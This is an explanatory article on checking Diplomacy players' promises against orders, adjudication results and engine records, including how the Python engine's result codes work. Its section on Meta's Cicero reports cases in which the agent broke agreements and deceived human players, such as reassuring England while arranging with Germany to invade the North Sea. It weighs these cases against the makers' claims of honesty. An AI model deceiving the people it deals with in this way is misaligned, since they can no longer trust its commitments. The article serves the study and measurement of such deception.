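# Checking Diplomacy promises against submitted orders and adjudicated results

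## What happens between a promise and its result in a Diplomacy turn

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, designed by Allan B. Calhamer. Each player runs one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia or Turkey. Chance decides only who plays which power, so a player gets ahead by persuading others to help and judging whether they will keep their word. The players now include agents built on large language models, and researchers search the agents' conversations for promises and check them against what the agents then did. Here, a promise is a statement by one player (the promiser) to another (the promisee) about what the promiser's units will or will not do. Agreeing to the other player's proposal also counts.

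Several things happen between a promise and the position at the end of a Diplomacy turn, and each leaves its own record. Checking a promise therefore takes more than a side-by-side comparison, even though all the orders in a game become public. A player can order exactly what it promised and have the order fail, or order something else and still see the promised outcome occur. Telling these cases apart requires a working knowledge of some of the rules.

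### From talk to orders

Each turn begins with negotiation, for which the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), allows 30 minutes on the first turn and 15 on each later one. Players may talk privately in small groups, trade information, spread rumours, make threats and even sign documents, but none of this is binding.

Then each player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same time, so nobody can adjust to what another player has written. The adjudicator, a person or program, applies the rules to all the orders at once and works out the result of each. A legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake. A unit with an illegal order, or no order, holds its position.

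In one of the rulebook's worked examples, Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that it will leave. Germany believes this and orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. But Russia orders its army to hold, which blocks the German army, which in turn blocks the German fleet. All three units stay where they were, so someone who looked only at the map afterwards could not tell which player had broken its word.

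### The four orders and how strength decides between them

The map consists of provinces on land and at sea, and each holds at most one unit. Armies occupy land provinces, while fleets occupy sea provinces and coastal ones. In an ordinary turn a unit can do one of four things:

- Hold: the unit stays where it is.
- Move: the unit tries to enter a neighbouring province. If another unit is already there, the move is an attack.
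- Support: the unit stays where it is and lends its strength to another unit, which may belong to any player.
- Convoy: a fleet at sea carries an army from one coast to another. Several fleets in neighbouring sea provinces can form a chain.

Each unit has a strength of one, plus one for every valid support it receives. To enter a province, a unit must be stronger than every other unit trying to enter and any unit that stays there. If the two strongest sides are equal, neither gets in. This is a standoff in the rulebook, and players also call it a bounce. The units that bounced stay where they started, and any unit already in the disputed province stays there. If an attack beats the unit in a province, that unit is dislodged and must retreat or leave the board.

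Other rules limit what a promised attack can achieve. Two units cannot swap places unless at least one of them travels by convoy. A power cannot dislodge its own unit, and its support cannot help another power dislodge that unit.

Most promises between allies are about support orders. The supporting unit must be able to move into the province where it gives support, but it need not border the unit it helps. A fleet in Rome cannot support a move into Venice, because no fleet can sail there from Rome in one turn. The support order must also match what the other unit does. In the rulebook's example, an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia. The support then has no effect, and it does not help the army in Munich defend itself. Likewise, support for a unit to stay in place lapses if that unit tries to move. A legal support order that has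 no effect because of such a mismatch is called a void support.

Renegade Game Studios states that a player can support another player's unit without consent, and that the other player cannot refuse the support. Unwanted support can therefore push a unit into a province that its owner meant to keep empty by bouncing two of their own units there.

### When an attack cuts a support

A player can give a promised support in good faith and still see another player cancel it. There are two ways to cut a support:

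1. A unit of another power attacks the supporting unit from any province except the one at which the support is aimed. The attack need not succeed. A single unsupported army that bounces off the supporter is enough.
2. An attack from any province, including the one at which the support is aimed, dislodges the supporting unit.

A support is aimed at the province the supported unit is moving to or, if that unit stays put, the province it occupies. A power cannot cut its own support, so a German attack on a German unit does not cut that unit's support.

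The rulebook's sample game shows the first rule, and then its exception, in the fighting around Belgium. In Spring 1902 a French army in Burgundy supports a French fleet moving from Picardy to Belgium, while Germany sends an army there from Holland with support from Ruhr. Germany also attacks Burgundy from Munich. That attack fails to take Burgundy but cuts the French support, so Germany enters Belgium with a strength of two against one. In the following turn the German army in Belgium supports an attack from Ruhr on Burgundy, and France attacks Belgium from Burgundy. The German support stands because the French attack comes from the province the support is aimed at and is too weak to dislodge the army in Belgium. France therefore loses Burgundy. Without this exception, a unit under attack could often save itself by attacking one of the supporters.

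An attack from the province where support is aimed does cut that support if it dislodges the supporting unit. In another of the rulebook's diagrams, a German army in Silesia supports a German fleet's move into Prussia, and the Russian army in Prussia attacks Silesia with support from Warsaw. The attack dislodges the German army, so its support is cut even though the attack came from Prussia.

Convoys add one rare complication, which arises when a convoyed army attacks a unit that is supporting an attack on a fleet the convoy needs. If the army's arrival cuts that support, the fleet survives and the army arrives. If the fleet is dislodged first, the army never arrives to cut the support. The ordinary rules allow both outcomes, so a special rule applies, under which the support is not cut unless the army has another sea route that remains open.

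For everything else, it is usually enough to "cut the support first", as Kruijswijk recommends teaching people in *The Math of Adjudication*, though he also shows a tangle of convoys where that advice fails. He wrote the Diplomacy Adjudicator Test Cases to test his own algorithm systematically, and several newer Diplomacy programs have also used them.

### Retreats and builds

Retreats come after the moves. A dislodged unit may retreat to a neighbouring province that it could ordinarily enter, unless that province is occupied, is the one its attacker came from, or was left empty by a bounce in the same turn. If two units retreat to the same place, both leave the board. A player may also choose to disband a dislodged unit.

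The game year has two such turns, Spring and Fall. After the Fall turn, players count their supply centres, the 34 marked provinces that sustain units. A player takes a centre by having a unit in it at the end of a Fall turn, so a unit that only passes through in Spring does not take it. Players with more centres than units may build new units in their free home centres, and players with too few centres must remove units. Eighteen centres win the game. The rulebook forbids discussion before retreats and builds, so any promise about them must come from an earlier conversation.

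### The records a game leaves

A researcher checking a promise may have five records: the messages, the submitted orders, the accepted orders, the results and the new position. How these relate depends on the software. A common choice is the open-source Python engine "diplomacy", with code and field descriptions by Paquette (2019).

The engine stores each message under its phase, with the sender, the recipient (one power or all powers), the text and a time stamp in microseconds. The time stamp matters because a later message may withdraw an earlier promise.

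The submitted order is what the player hands in, and the accepted order is what the engine uses. They are usually the same, but the engine tidies orders as they arrive, adding a missing unit type or correcting the coast a fleet is on. If a player orders the same unit twice, the later valid order normally replaces the earlier one. Under the default settings, the engine drops an invalid order and the unit holds. The engine's order history then has no entry for that unit, not even a hold. The history contains the accepted orders, although a description in the code calls them the submitted orders. To preserve the original order, a researcher has to log it before it reaches the engine or switch on the optional NO_CHECK rule. With that rule on, the engine stores the raw movement orders and marks the invalid ones as void.

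Each unit's results are a list of result codes. *Source code for diplomacy.utils.order_results* (Paquette, 2019) defines nine of these codes, and the game's source code shows where each one occurs.

| Code | Phase | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| OK (prints as an empty string) | Builds | A build or removal succeeded |
| no convoy | Movement | An army has no working sea route. Supports and convoy orders tied to the failed route can also get this code |
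| bounce | Movement, retreats | A move was not strong enough, or would have dislodged a unit of the same power. In retreats, two units chose the same province |
| void | All | A support or convoy order did not match the other unit's order, or a support would have helped to dislodge the supporter's own side. In retreats and builds, an invalid order |
| cut | Movement | An attack cancelled the support |
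| dislodged | Movement | An attack drove the unit out |
| disrupted | Movement | An attack broke up a fleet's convoy. The engine replaces this code with "dislodged" if the fleet is in fact driven out |
| disband | Retreats | A dislodged unit left the board |
| maybe | None in the documented results | A provisional mark while the engine works out convoys |

In the movement phase, a successful order gets an empty list instead of a code. A unit that holds because the engine threw out its order also gets an empty list if nothing dislodges it, so the result alone is not enough to tell a support that worked from one that was thrown out. A unit can also get more than one code. For example, a supporting unit that loses its province may get both "cut" and "dislodged".

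The last of the five records is the board position. It is easy to misread because the engine saves the board under each phase's name before it resolves that phase. The entry for Spring 1902 movement therefore shows where the units stood when the players wrote their orders, and the entry for the next phase shows the new position. Which of the five records to compare with a promise depends on whether the question is about what the promiser chose or what the promisee got.

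### A promised support into Belgium

The rest of the discussion uses one position. Germany has armies in Ruhr and Munich, France has armies in Burgundy and Picardy, and England has an army in Holland and a fleet in the North Sea. Belgium is empty, and the other units on the board are too far away to matter. Belgium borders Ruhr, Burgundy, Picardy, Holland and the North Sea, so all three powers can reach it.

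During the talks, Germany promises France that it will support the French army's move from Burgundy to Belgium. The order that would carry this out is usually written "A Ruh S A Bur–Bel", which means that the army in Ruhr supports the army in Burgundy in its move to Belgium. An army in Munich could not give this support because Munich does not border Belgium.

In the simple case, Germany submits that order and France submits the matching move. England also wants Belgium and orders its fleet there. The other three units hold.

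| Power | Accepted order | Result code |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A Ruh S A Bur–Bel | none |
| Germany | A Mun holds | none |
| France | A Bur–Bel | none |
| France | A Pic holds | none |
| England | F Nth–Bel | bounce |
| England | A Hol holds | none |

The adjudicator first checks whether any support has been cut. Nobody has attacked Ruhr, so the German support is valid. The French army moves with a strength of two, one for itself and one for the support from Ruhr, and the English fleet moves with a strength of one. France therefore occupies Belgium, and the fleet stays in the North Sea. If the army in Ruhr had held instead, both moves would have had a strength of one and Belgium would have remained empty.

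Here all five records agree. The message contains the promise, the submitted and accepted orders both carry it out, the support has no failure code, and the next position shows a French army in Belgium. A single changed order could make them disagree. The English army in Holland, which borders Ruhr, could have cut the support by attacking Ruhr. The German army in Munich is next to Burgundy, which the French army has just left.

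## Choosing what to compare the promise with

Someone checking a promise can compare it with five different things:

- The promiser's plan at the moment of speaking. This measures sincerity, or whether Germany meant it when it told France that it would support the move to Belgium.
- The submitted order. This measures whether the promiser did what it said it would do.
- The result of that order. This measures whether the promised help worked.
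- The new position. This measures what the promisee ended up with.
- The promiser's conduct over several turns. This measures loyalty to an alliance, a truce or an agreement to keep units out of an area.

The same promise can count as kept under one comparison and broken under another. Suppose Germany promises to support France's move into Belgium and means it, but changes its mind a minute before the deadline and orders its army to hold. Germany was sincere when it made the promise but still broke it. If England stays out of Belgium that turn, France takes the province anyway. The best-known argument about an agent's honesty in Diplomacy concerns Meta's Cicero, and it is largely about which of these comparisons to make.

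### Three German orders and one map

The position is the easiest of the five to obtain and the least useful for this purpose. The Belgian example illustrates why if the units and the German promise stay the same but the orders change. England orders its army from Holland to Ruhr and its fleet from the North Sea to Belgium. France orders its army to Belgium, and the armies in Munich and Picardy hold. Germany could do any of three things with its army in Ruhr.

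| German order | What happens in Ruhr | What happens in Belgium | Result code for the German army |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Ruh S A Bur–Bel | The English attack bounces but cuts the support | France and England bounce, one against one | cut |
| A Ruh holds | The English attack bounces | France and England bounce, one against one | none |
| A Ruh–Bel | The English attack bounces because the German army never gets out | Three units bounce, each with a strength of one | bounce |

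Every unit ends where it began in all three cases. Germany kept its promise in one, ignored it in another, and in the last tried to take the province it had promised to help France win. A method that looks only at the positions before and after the turn cannot distinguish these cases, because those positions are the same in each.

Positions can also make a broken promise look kept. If England leaves its units where they are, the French army enters Belgium with or without German help, so a checker who looks only at the map will credit Germany with keeping a promise it ignored. Positions are still useful for estimating how much a player gained or lost, but that is a question about harm rather than about whether the promise was kept.

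The result codes work better here, since each of the three German orders gets a different one. But the codes mean little without the orders, because a successful support gets no code either. If the test is whether the support succeeded, all three Germanys fail, including the honest one.

### The case for orders

The promiser controls only its own orders. Germany can order its army in Ruhr to support France, but it cannot control whether England attacks Ruhr or whether France remembers to move. A test that marks Germany down when its support is cut partly measures how well England played, and it would make players look less honest for offering help in crowded parts of the map.

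A promise counts as broken if the promiser's orders do not satisfy it, whatever happens on the board. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used much the same test on 24 games between people and Cicero, checking whether each move a player had committed to appeared in that player's final orders. A player's motive does not affect the result. In one of their examples, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, but moves to Denmark to defend against France and does not tell England. They count this as a broken commitment, and even as deception, because England may have used one of its own orders to support the move to Sweden.

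Calling it a broken promise seems right, since England loses the same amount whatever Germany's motive was, and Germany could have sent a message. Calling it deception is more doubtful, because Germany may have meant what it said. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake, so a list of broken promises may include some that weren't lies. They also note that a player who claims to have mistyped an order may be lying to cover up a deliberate breach.

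When the submitted and accepted orders differ, the submitted order is closer to what the promiser chose. If the engine rejects an agent's badly written support order, the accepted orders make it look as if the agent had decided not to help.

### The case for plans

To say that a player lied, a researcher needs some evidence of what the player intended when it sent the message. The player's later orders are a poor substitute. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) faced this problem when preparing Cicero's training data, as they describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*. They wanted to label each message from human games with the actions it expressed, but couldn't rely on the orders players went on to give, because the sender might have been lying or later messages might have changed the sender's plans. So they trained a model to predict orders from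 conversation, using cases where the player seemed to be truthful, and gave it the conversation only up to the message being labelled. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method. The labels identify what a message commits its sender to, but not whether the sender meant it.

The record of a game doesn't normally show what human players planned. Wongkamjan and colleagues had players enter the moves they had in mind before each round of talks and mark each message they sent as true, false or neutral. An honest player may change plans during the talks before making a promise, so the entered moves may be out of date. The marks depend on players' candour and on what each of them considers a lie. Players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, while the comparison with final orders flagged 98 human messages as broken commitments. One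 reason for the difference is that players can lie about things other than their own moves, such as what a third player told them.

Software agents can be easier to study because some compute an explicit plan that researchers can log. Reasoning that an agent merely writes down before it speaks is weaker evidence. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which language models gave explanations for their answers that did not reflect the real reasons.

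### Promises of acts and promises of results

One reason to check results is that the promisee cares about them. France wants German support because it wants Belgium, and it may have left Burgundy open to get it. Players also often promise the outcome itself, as in "you will have Belgium". Checking that promise only against Germany's support order tests something weaker than what Germany said.

Contract lawyers face a similar problem. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute, publishes model rules for international commercial contracts, and article 5.1.4 separates two kinds of duty. Under the current wording (UNIDROIT, 2016), a party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances.

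UNIDROIT (2004) illustrates the difference between promising a result and promising an effort in its official comments. A builder who undertakes that "the work will be completed before 31 December" has promised a result, while one who undertakes "to try to complete the work" by then has promised an effort. A distributor who promises 15,000 sales and makes 13,000 has broken the promise. A distributor who promises best efforts to expand sales must do what a reasonable distributor would, such as advertising and visiting customers, but need not reach any particular number.

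The distinction helps with Diplomacy promises, though it does not line up with them perfectly.

If Germany says "I will support your move to Belgium", it is promising to submit a specific order, which it can certainly do. If England then cuts the support, Germany has still kept its promise.

"I will try to get you into Belgium" is a promise of effort. On this board the only useful effort is the same support order, since the army in Munich cannot reach Belgium. Supporting makes Germany no less safe, because a supporting unit defends its own province as strongly as one that holds, so if Germany simply holds, it has not tried. The two promises differ when Germany urgently needs the army for something else. If someone threatens Munich and Germany uses its army in Ruhr to support the defence, it has broken "I will support" but arguably not "I will try".

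Germany's promise of support covers only its own army's orders. If Germany adds "It will work," that is a forecast that depends on everybody's orders, so England can make it wrong even if Germany keeps its promise.

"You will have Belgium" is the difficult one because it sounds like a guarantee. Article 5.1.5 lists four factors for deciding which kind of duty a party has taken on, namely the wording, the price and other terms, the normal degree of risk, and the other party's influence over performance. UNIDROIT gives the example of a space agency that undertakes to launch a satellite when 22% of past launches have failed. Nobody can expect the agency to guarantee success, but a supplier who promises 20 tons of steel on a certain date does guarantee delivery. In another example, a company that trains a customer's engineers cannot promise that they will master a new process, because that depends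 partly on whether they attend and listen.

The Belgium case resembles both the satellite and the training course. Three powers can reach the province, so the risk is high, and France has to order its own army to move. Both facts favour reading the German sentence as a promise to help. But if France gave up a supply centre elsewhere in return for Belgium, it had reason to expect more than an attempt, which could favour reading the sentence as a promise of the province itself.

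When a speaker's intention is unclear to the listener, the words mean, under article 4.2, what a reasonable person of the same kind as the listener would take them to mean. In Diplomacy, that person would be a competent player in France's seat, who knows that supports can be cut. No promise in Diplomacy is binding, so the comparison with contracts helps only with interpreting the words.

The promise "you will have Belgium" requires different things of Germany's own units depending on the conversation. At the least, Germany must stay out of Belgium. If Germany said it in reply to a French request for support, Germany has also agreed to give that support. The table checks the three earlier German orders against several wordings of the promise. The units end in the same places in every cell.

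| What Germany told France | Germany supports and England cuts it | Germany holds | Germany moves to Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will support your move to Belgium" | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| "I will try to get you into Belgium" | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| "I will stay out of Belgium" | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| "You will have Belgium", in reply to a request for support | Kept, but no result | Broken, and no result | Broken, and no result |
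| "You will have Belgium", with no mention of support | Kept, but no result | Kept, but no result | Broken, and no result |

Promises of results therefore need two labels, one for whether the promiser submitted the orders needed on its side and one for whether the result occurred. Combining them hides a kind of unreliability that matters to allies. An agent that guarantees provinces it has little chance of delivering can submit the right orders every time, but the results it promises will rarely occur.

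The two labels together also don't establish who was to blame. For example, when Germany holds instead of giving the promised support, France fails to take Belgium, but it would have failed anyway because the English attack would have cut that support. To establish this in a real game, one has to re-run the adjudicator with the promised order in place of the submitted one.

### Promises that last several turns

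Some promises are too broad to check against one turn's orders. For example, players may agree to work together against Austria, to leave a border undefended, or not to attack each other. These agreements are often the most important, and comparing single moves can miss them. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which Turkey proposes an alliance and Italy, a human player, accepts on the condition that Turkey does not build too many fleets. Italy was deceiving Turkey, but the researchers' method could not detect this because the agreement named no move.

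Promises that cover several turns are still checked against the orders, but over more turns. A promise not to attack for a year is easy to check because it rules out certain orders in each turn of that year. Agreements with no end date are harder to check because two careful people could disagree about whether the agreement was still in force. Few players expect an alliance to last until the end of a game that only one of them can win, and by the time one player attacks, the other may already have built fleets they promised not to build.

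Contract law again offers a workable rule. Under article 5.1.8 of the UNIDROIT principles, either party may end a contract of indefinite length by giving notice a reasonable time in advance. By analogy, a player breaks an open-ended truce by attacking without warning, but not by announcing that it is over and attacking the following year. Few players will give such notice, because attacking an ally in Diplomacy usually depends on surprise. Recording how many turns passed before the attack is also useful, because it distinguishes a betrayal after six turns of alliance from one after a single turn.

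### The dispute over Cicero

Cicero combines a language model with a planning program. Meta (2022) presented it as an agent that uses its plans to control what it says, including what it tells other players about those plans. Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022 and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful", but Park and colleagues, who examined transcripts from the same experiment, call it "an expert liar".

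The makers' claim rests on how Cicero produces a message:

1. The planning program predicts what the other players will order, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's own orders.
2. The language model writes a message based on those orders and on the orders that Cicero would like the recipient to give.
3. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, fit the plan badly or would hurt Cicero's prospects.
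4. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message.
5. At the end of the turn it submits its latest plan.

A message about the current turn should therefore match what Cicero intends when it sends the message. Experts judged that 93% of the messages written for 126 game situations, before any filtering, were consistent with Cicero's plan. In a separate test on 1,013 messages, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of those it should have caught. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans.

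Cicero can still break an earlier promise. It chooses the orders that maximise expected value plus 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversation. A promise therefore affects the choice only to the extent that people who make such promises tend to keep them, and the small weight keeps that effect small. Statements about later turns are even less closely tied to Cicero's play, because the planned actions behind them come from a model that imitates humans, not from the planning program.

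Cicero's creators acknowledged this limit. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, as saying that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that its messages correspond to what it currently plans, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". In a Reddit question session in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, also said that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed but does not lie on purpose to mislead opponents.

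Park and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an honest commitment must be sincere when the player makes it and the player must then uphold it. They define deception by its pattern of effects on other people's beliefs, without requiring an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own. On this view, a change of plan does not excuse Cicero for breaking a commitment. In one game they describe, Cicero, playing France, agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

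The two sides largely agree that Cicero made agreements and later acted against them. The makers compare each message with the plan behind it, while Park and colleagues also compare it with what Cicero did afterwards. Whether Cicero kept a promise depends on its later conduct, so the makers' standard is too weak to settle that question. Their standard is a reasonable test of whether Cicero lied, and the demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia do not show that Cicero failed it.

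But Park and colleagues also describe a case that they say a change of mind cannot explain. Cicero, again playing France, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had therefore settled on the betrayal before it made the promise.

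This is strong evidence against a single, innocent change of mind, but it does not quite prove that Cicero was planning the invasion when it reassured England. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so the plan could have changed back and forth as it talked to England and Germany in turn. In that case the reassurance was sincere, but only in a sense that was useless to England, which could not rely on it beyond the next message. Alternatively, the plan could have stayed the same and a message that contradicted it could have passed the filter, in which case Cicero failed its makers' own standard. A log of Cicero's planned orders at each message would settle which of these happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's plans in their own games, so asking for such a log is practical.

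*We need to talk about Cicero* offers another explanation: Meta never made clear how long Cicero's words and actions had to agree, and Cicero exploited the gap. The criticism of Meta is fair for later turns, but within a turn, the published design implies that words and actions had to agree only until the next message. It also seems unnecessary to suppose that Cicero exploited anything, since a planner that gives old promises almost no weight would drop them anyway.

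Cicero looks more honest when its messages are compared with its final orders than it does in Park and colleagues' account. Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Yet the players suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of those from other humans. Their suspicions are weak evidence because they knew a computer was in the game and correctly spotted only five lies across 2,276 messages between humans.

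The figures for broken commitments are not very reliable either. Only about half of the messages the method flagged contained a broken commitment, and it missed 29% of the true cases. More importantly, the method checks only for specific moves, so it cannot detect a betrayed alliance, whereas Park and colleagues' examples concern a truce, a demilitarised zone and a promise of protection. Park and colleagues present selected cases and do not estimate how often Cicero betrayed its partners. Cicero may well have kept its promises about individual moves more often than the humans did and still have been an unreliable ally.

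## Matching a promise to the submitted orders

Once a promise is on the list, the simplest test is to look for the promised order among the orders the promiser submitted. Wongkamjan and colleagues put this as a formula. Let *a* be the action that one player told another it would take, and let *A* be that player's final orders for the turn. Then

BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 otherwise,

where BC stands for "broken commitment" and ∉ means "is not in". If Germany promised France A Ruh S A Bur–Bel and Germany's orders don't include it, the value is 1. The value is the same if France suggested the support and Germany only replied "sure".

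The rule suits a promise that names one complete order, but players rarely talk that way. The same team had annotators translate 8,878 utterances from earlier Diplomacy games into a formal notation. About half were not about play. Of the other 4,466, only 598 gave full information. Another 3,306 left out a detail such as the unit's type, location or nationality, and in 562 the speaker agreed to something without saying what. A promise with a missing detail cannot appear in a list of orders because it is not a complete order.

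### Promises as sets of acceptable orders

A more general test uses the player's order set, which is the complete list of that player's orders for one phase, with one order for each unit. Counting only the six units in the Belgian example, Germany's army in Ruhr has 19 possible orders and its army in Munich has 16, so Germany can choose among 304 order sets. The order sets that would satisfy a promise form its satisfying set. Germany kept its promise if the order set it submitted is in the satisfying set, and broke it otherwise. The formula above is the special case in which the satisfying set consists of every order set that includes *a*.

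| What Germany promises France | Order sets that satisfy it | Number out of 304 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruhr will support Burgundy to Belgium" | Ruhr gives that support, Munich does anything | 16 |
| "I will support you into Belgium" | Ruhr supports Burgundy or Picardy to Belgium, Munich does anything | 32 |
| "Either Ruhr supports Burgundy to Belgium or Munich goes back to Berlin" | At least one of the two happens | 34 |
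| "I will stay out of Burgundy" | Neither army moves to Burgundy | 270 |
| "I will stay out of Burgundy and help nobody else in" | Neither army moves to Burgundy or supports a move there | 208 |

Some promises are easier to keep by accident than others (last column). If Germany picked its orders at random, it would stay out of Burgundy 89% of the time but give the specific support only 5% of the time.

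Even a promise that sounds like a single order may be satisfied by several different orders. In one of the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, England told Germany "Yeah I am holding London" and then sent its army from London to Edinburgh, which broke the promise on any reading. If the army had instead stayed in London and supported a neighbour, it would still have defended London, but a search for the exact hold order would have failed because the order was a support. The satisfying set should include every order that keeps the army in London.

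### When the promise leaves the unit unnamed

"I will support you into Belgium" names neither the German unit that gives the support nor the French unit that receives it. The map shows that the supporting unit must be the army in Ruhr, because no other German unit can reach Belgium, but the French unit could move from either Burgundy or Picardy.

The conversation may show which French army Germany promised to support. If France said it was coming from Burgundy, supporting Picardy breaks the promise. If neither player said, either support should count, even if Germany guesses wrong and its support is void. The satisfying set should depend only on what the two players could know before the deadline. It should not depend on which army France actually moved, because Germany didn't have this information when it wrote its orders.

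Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotators filled gaps similarly. They saw who was writing to whom, the season and, where available, the map. In one message, England tells Germany, "I will support you there," after suggesting that Germany could steal St Petersburg from Russia if it were in Sweden. The annotators could work out from the position that an English fleet in Norway would support a German fleet from the Skagerrak into Sweden.

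### Forbidden orders

In another game, Germany asked France "can we keep Burgundy clear?" and France replied "Yes, we can do that." France then moved into Burgundy, and the researchers' program correctly flagged a broken commitment. The formula is awkward for promises like this because nobody submits an order *not* to move. Satisfying sets avoid this problem, because one can list the forbidden orders and count every order set that contains none of them as keeping the promise.

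Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. Programs that negotiate in a formal language need a fixed answer. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* defines such a language and gives a strict answer. Players who agree to a demilitarised zone must remove any units they have in it. They may not order, support or convoy a unit into the zone, or retreat or build there, and the agreement continues beyond the current turn.

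A quick "yes" in conversation probably promises less. It certainly rules out moving to Burgundy that turn. Whether it also rules out supporting an Italian army into Burgundy is debatable, although France would have trouble convincing Germany that this kept to the spirit of the agreement. A sensible approach is to base the verdict on the narrow list, where a breach is hard to dispute, and to mark separately any orders that only the wide list forbids.

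If a player already has a unit in the province, keeping the province clear means ordering that unit to leave. In the Belgian example, France would have to order its army out of Burgundy. If the army bounces and ends the turn where it started, France has still kept its promise.

DAIDE also distinguishes two kinds of negative that are easy to confuse in English. NOT before an order means the player agrees not to give that order. NAR before an order means there is no agreement about it, so the player may give the order or not. "I won't support you into Belgium" is a promise that Germany can break. "I'm not promising to support you" allows all 304 order sets, so it should not be on the list of promises.

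### Either-or promises, bundles and double promises

A player keeps an either-or promise by submitting orders that satisfy at least one half of it. DAIDE's version, ORR, is explicitly inclusive, so a player who does both also keeps the promise. In the table's example, Germany may support France, withdraw from Munich, or do both. A checker who splits the sentence into two promises and applies the formula to each will wrongly report a breach whenever Germany does only one.

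When a promise joins several parts with "and", the submitted orders must satisfy every part. If Germany promises to support France and stay out of Burgundy, doing only one breaks the promise. Recording each part separately is useful because it shows which part failed.

A promise with several parts should not be judged by whether most of them were carried out. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared proposed orders with those that Cicero's strategy model predicted, in order to warn players about suspicious proposals before the deadline. One of its baseline methods flagged a proposal when at least as many orders differed as matched. That may be reasonable for a warning, but a similar rule for judging promises would excuse a player who carried out two harmless moves and withheld the one support that mattered.

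Promises to different players can also conflict. Suppose Germany promises France that its army in Ruhr will support a French move into Belgium, and promises England the same support for an English move there. Germany could keep either promise, but no order set is in both satisfying sets, so it will break at least one. A checker can detect the conflict before seeing any orders.

In DAIDE, the later of two conflicting agreements takes precedence. When both agreements are between the same two players, this is a change of plan that both know about. But if the rule also covered agreements with different players, Germany could release itself from a promise to France by privately promising England the opposite. A checker should therefore keep both promises and count whichever one Germany breaks as a failure.

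### Promises that fall due in a retreat or build phase

A promise can only be tested against orders from the phase in which it falls due. In DAIDE, a promised order applies by default to the next phase in which that type of order is valid. If Germany says in Spring 1902 that it will build an army in Berlin, the relevant orders are its builds at the end of that year. A program that compares every promise with the current movement orders will mark all such promises as broken.

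Finding the orders for a given phase is easy if the records keep each phase separate, as in the format described by *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), where each phase has its own board, orders, results and messages. Some negotiation systems name the phase in the deal, so it doesn't have to be inferred. In the system described by *Agent Madoff* (2019), a deal specifies both an order and the phase it applies to. That system doesn't allow agents to break deals, so their orders don't need to be checked against them.

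Build promises work much like the others. Any set of winter orders without a fleet build satisfies "I will not build a fleet". Italy's condition in the previous section's example, that Turkey should not build "too many fleets", can't be checked against orders until somebody decides how many is too many. A researcher can choose a number and state it, or have a language model judge whether the promise was kept, as *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) does for all its promises.

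Retreat promises are harder to match because the retreat may never happen. Under DAIDE's default, a promise to retreat to Kiel would stay open until the next retreat phase, which might be years later in the game. Players who make such promises usually mean the coming turn, so it is safer to tie the promise to the retreat phase immediately after that turn, unless the conversation suggests otherwise. If no attack dislodges the unit, the right label is "not due", because "kept" would give players credit for promises that were never tested.

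### Conditions that only the adjudicator can settle

Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example of a conditional promise to retreat. Turkey wrote to Italy, "If you retreat from Serbia into Budapest, then I'm in." Italy answered, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." Italy's answer most naturally means that it has a unit in Serbia and promises to retreat to Budapest if an attack drives the unit out.

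The orders for the movement phase cannot show whether Italy kept this promise. The check has to go in sequence:

1. Look up the movement results. If the Italian unit in Serbia was not dislodged, the promise is not due.
2. If it was dislodged, check whether the rules allowed it to retreat to Budapest. If they did not, Italy could not do what it promised, and the case needs a label of its own.
3. If Budapest was available, look up Italy's retreat order. A retreat to Budapest keeps the promise. A retreat elsewhere, or a decision to disband, breaks it.

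The researchers' software instead translated Italy's reply as "I will move to Serbia". This translation lost the condition, the type of order and the destination, and the resulting order was invalid. When Italy did not move to Serbia, the software reported a broken commitment. People can misread such sentences too. The paper's caption describes the condition as a Turkish unit leaving Serbia, which does not fit the conversation very well.

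Some conditions are easier to handle. DAIDE's documentation has an example in which England's support in Spring 1902 depends on whether Russia has built a fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg. Russia's build is public before England writes its spring orders, so England knows which promise applies.

Conditions about what another player does in the same turn are harder to handle because all players submit their orders at once. If Germany tells France "I will support Burgundy to Belgium if you move there", Germany must decide before it sees France's orders. The promise can still be checked against those orders. Germany was obliged to order the support only if France ordered the move. But if Germany says "I will attack Holland if England attacks you", it cannot learn of the English attack in time to respond that turn, so it makes more sense to test the promise against Germany's orders in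 the following turn.

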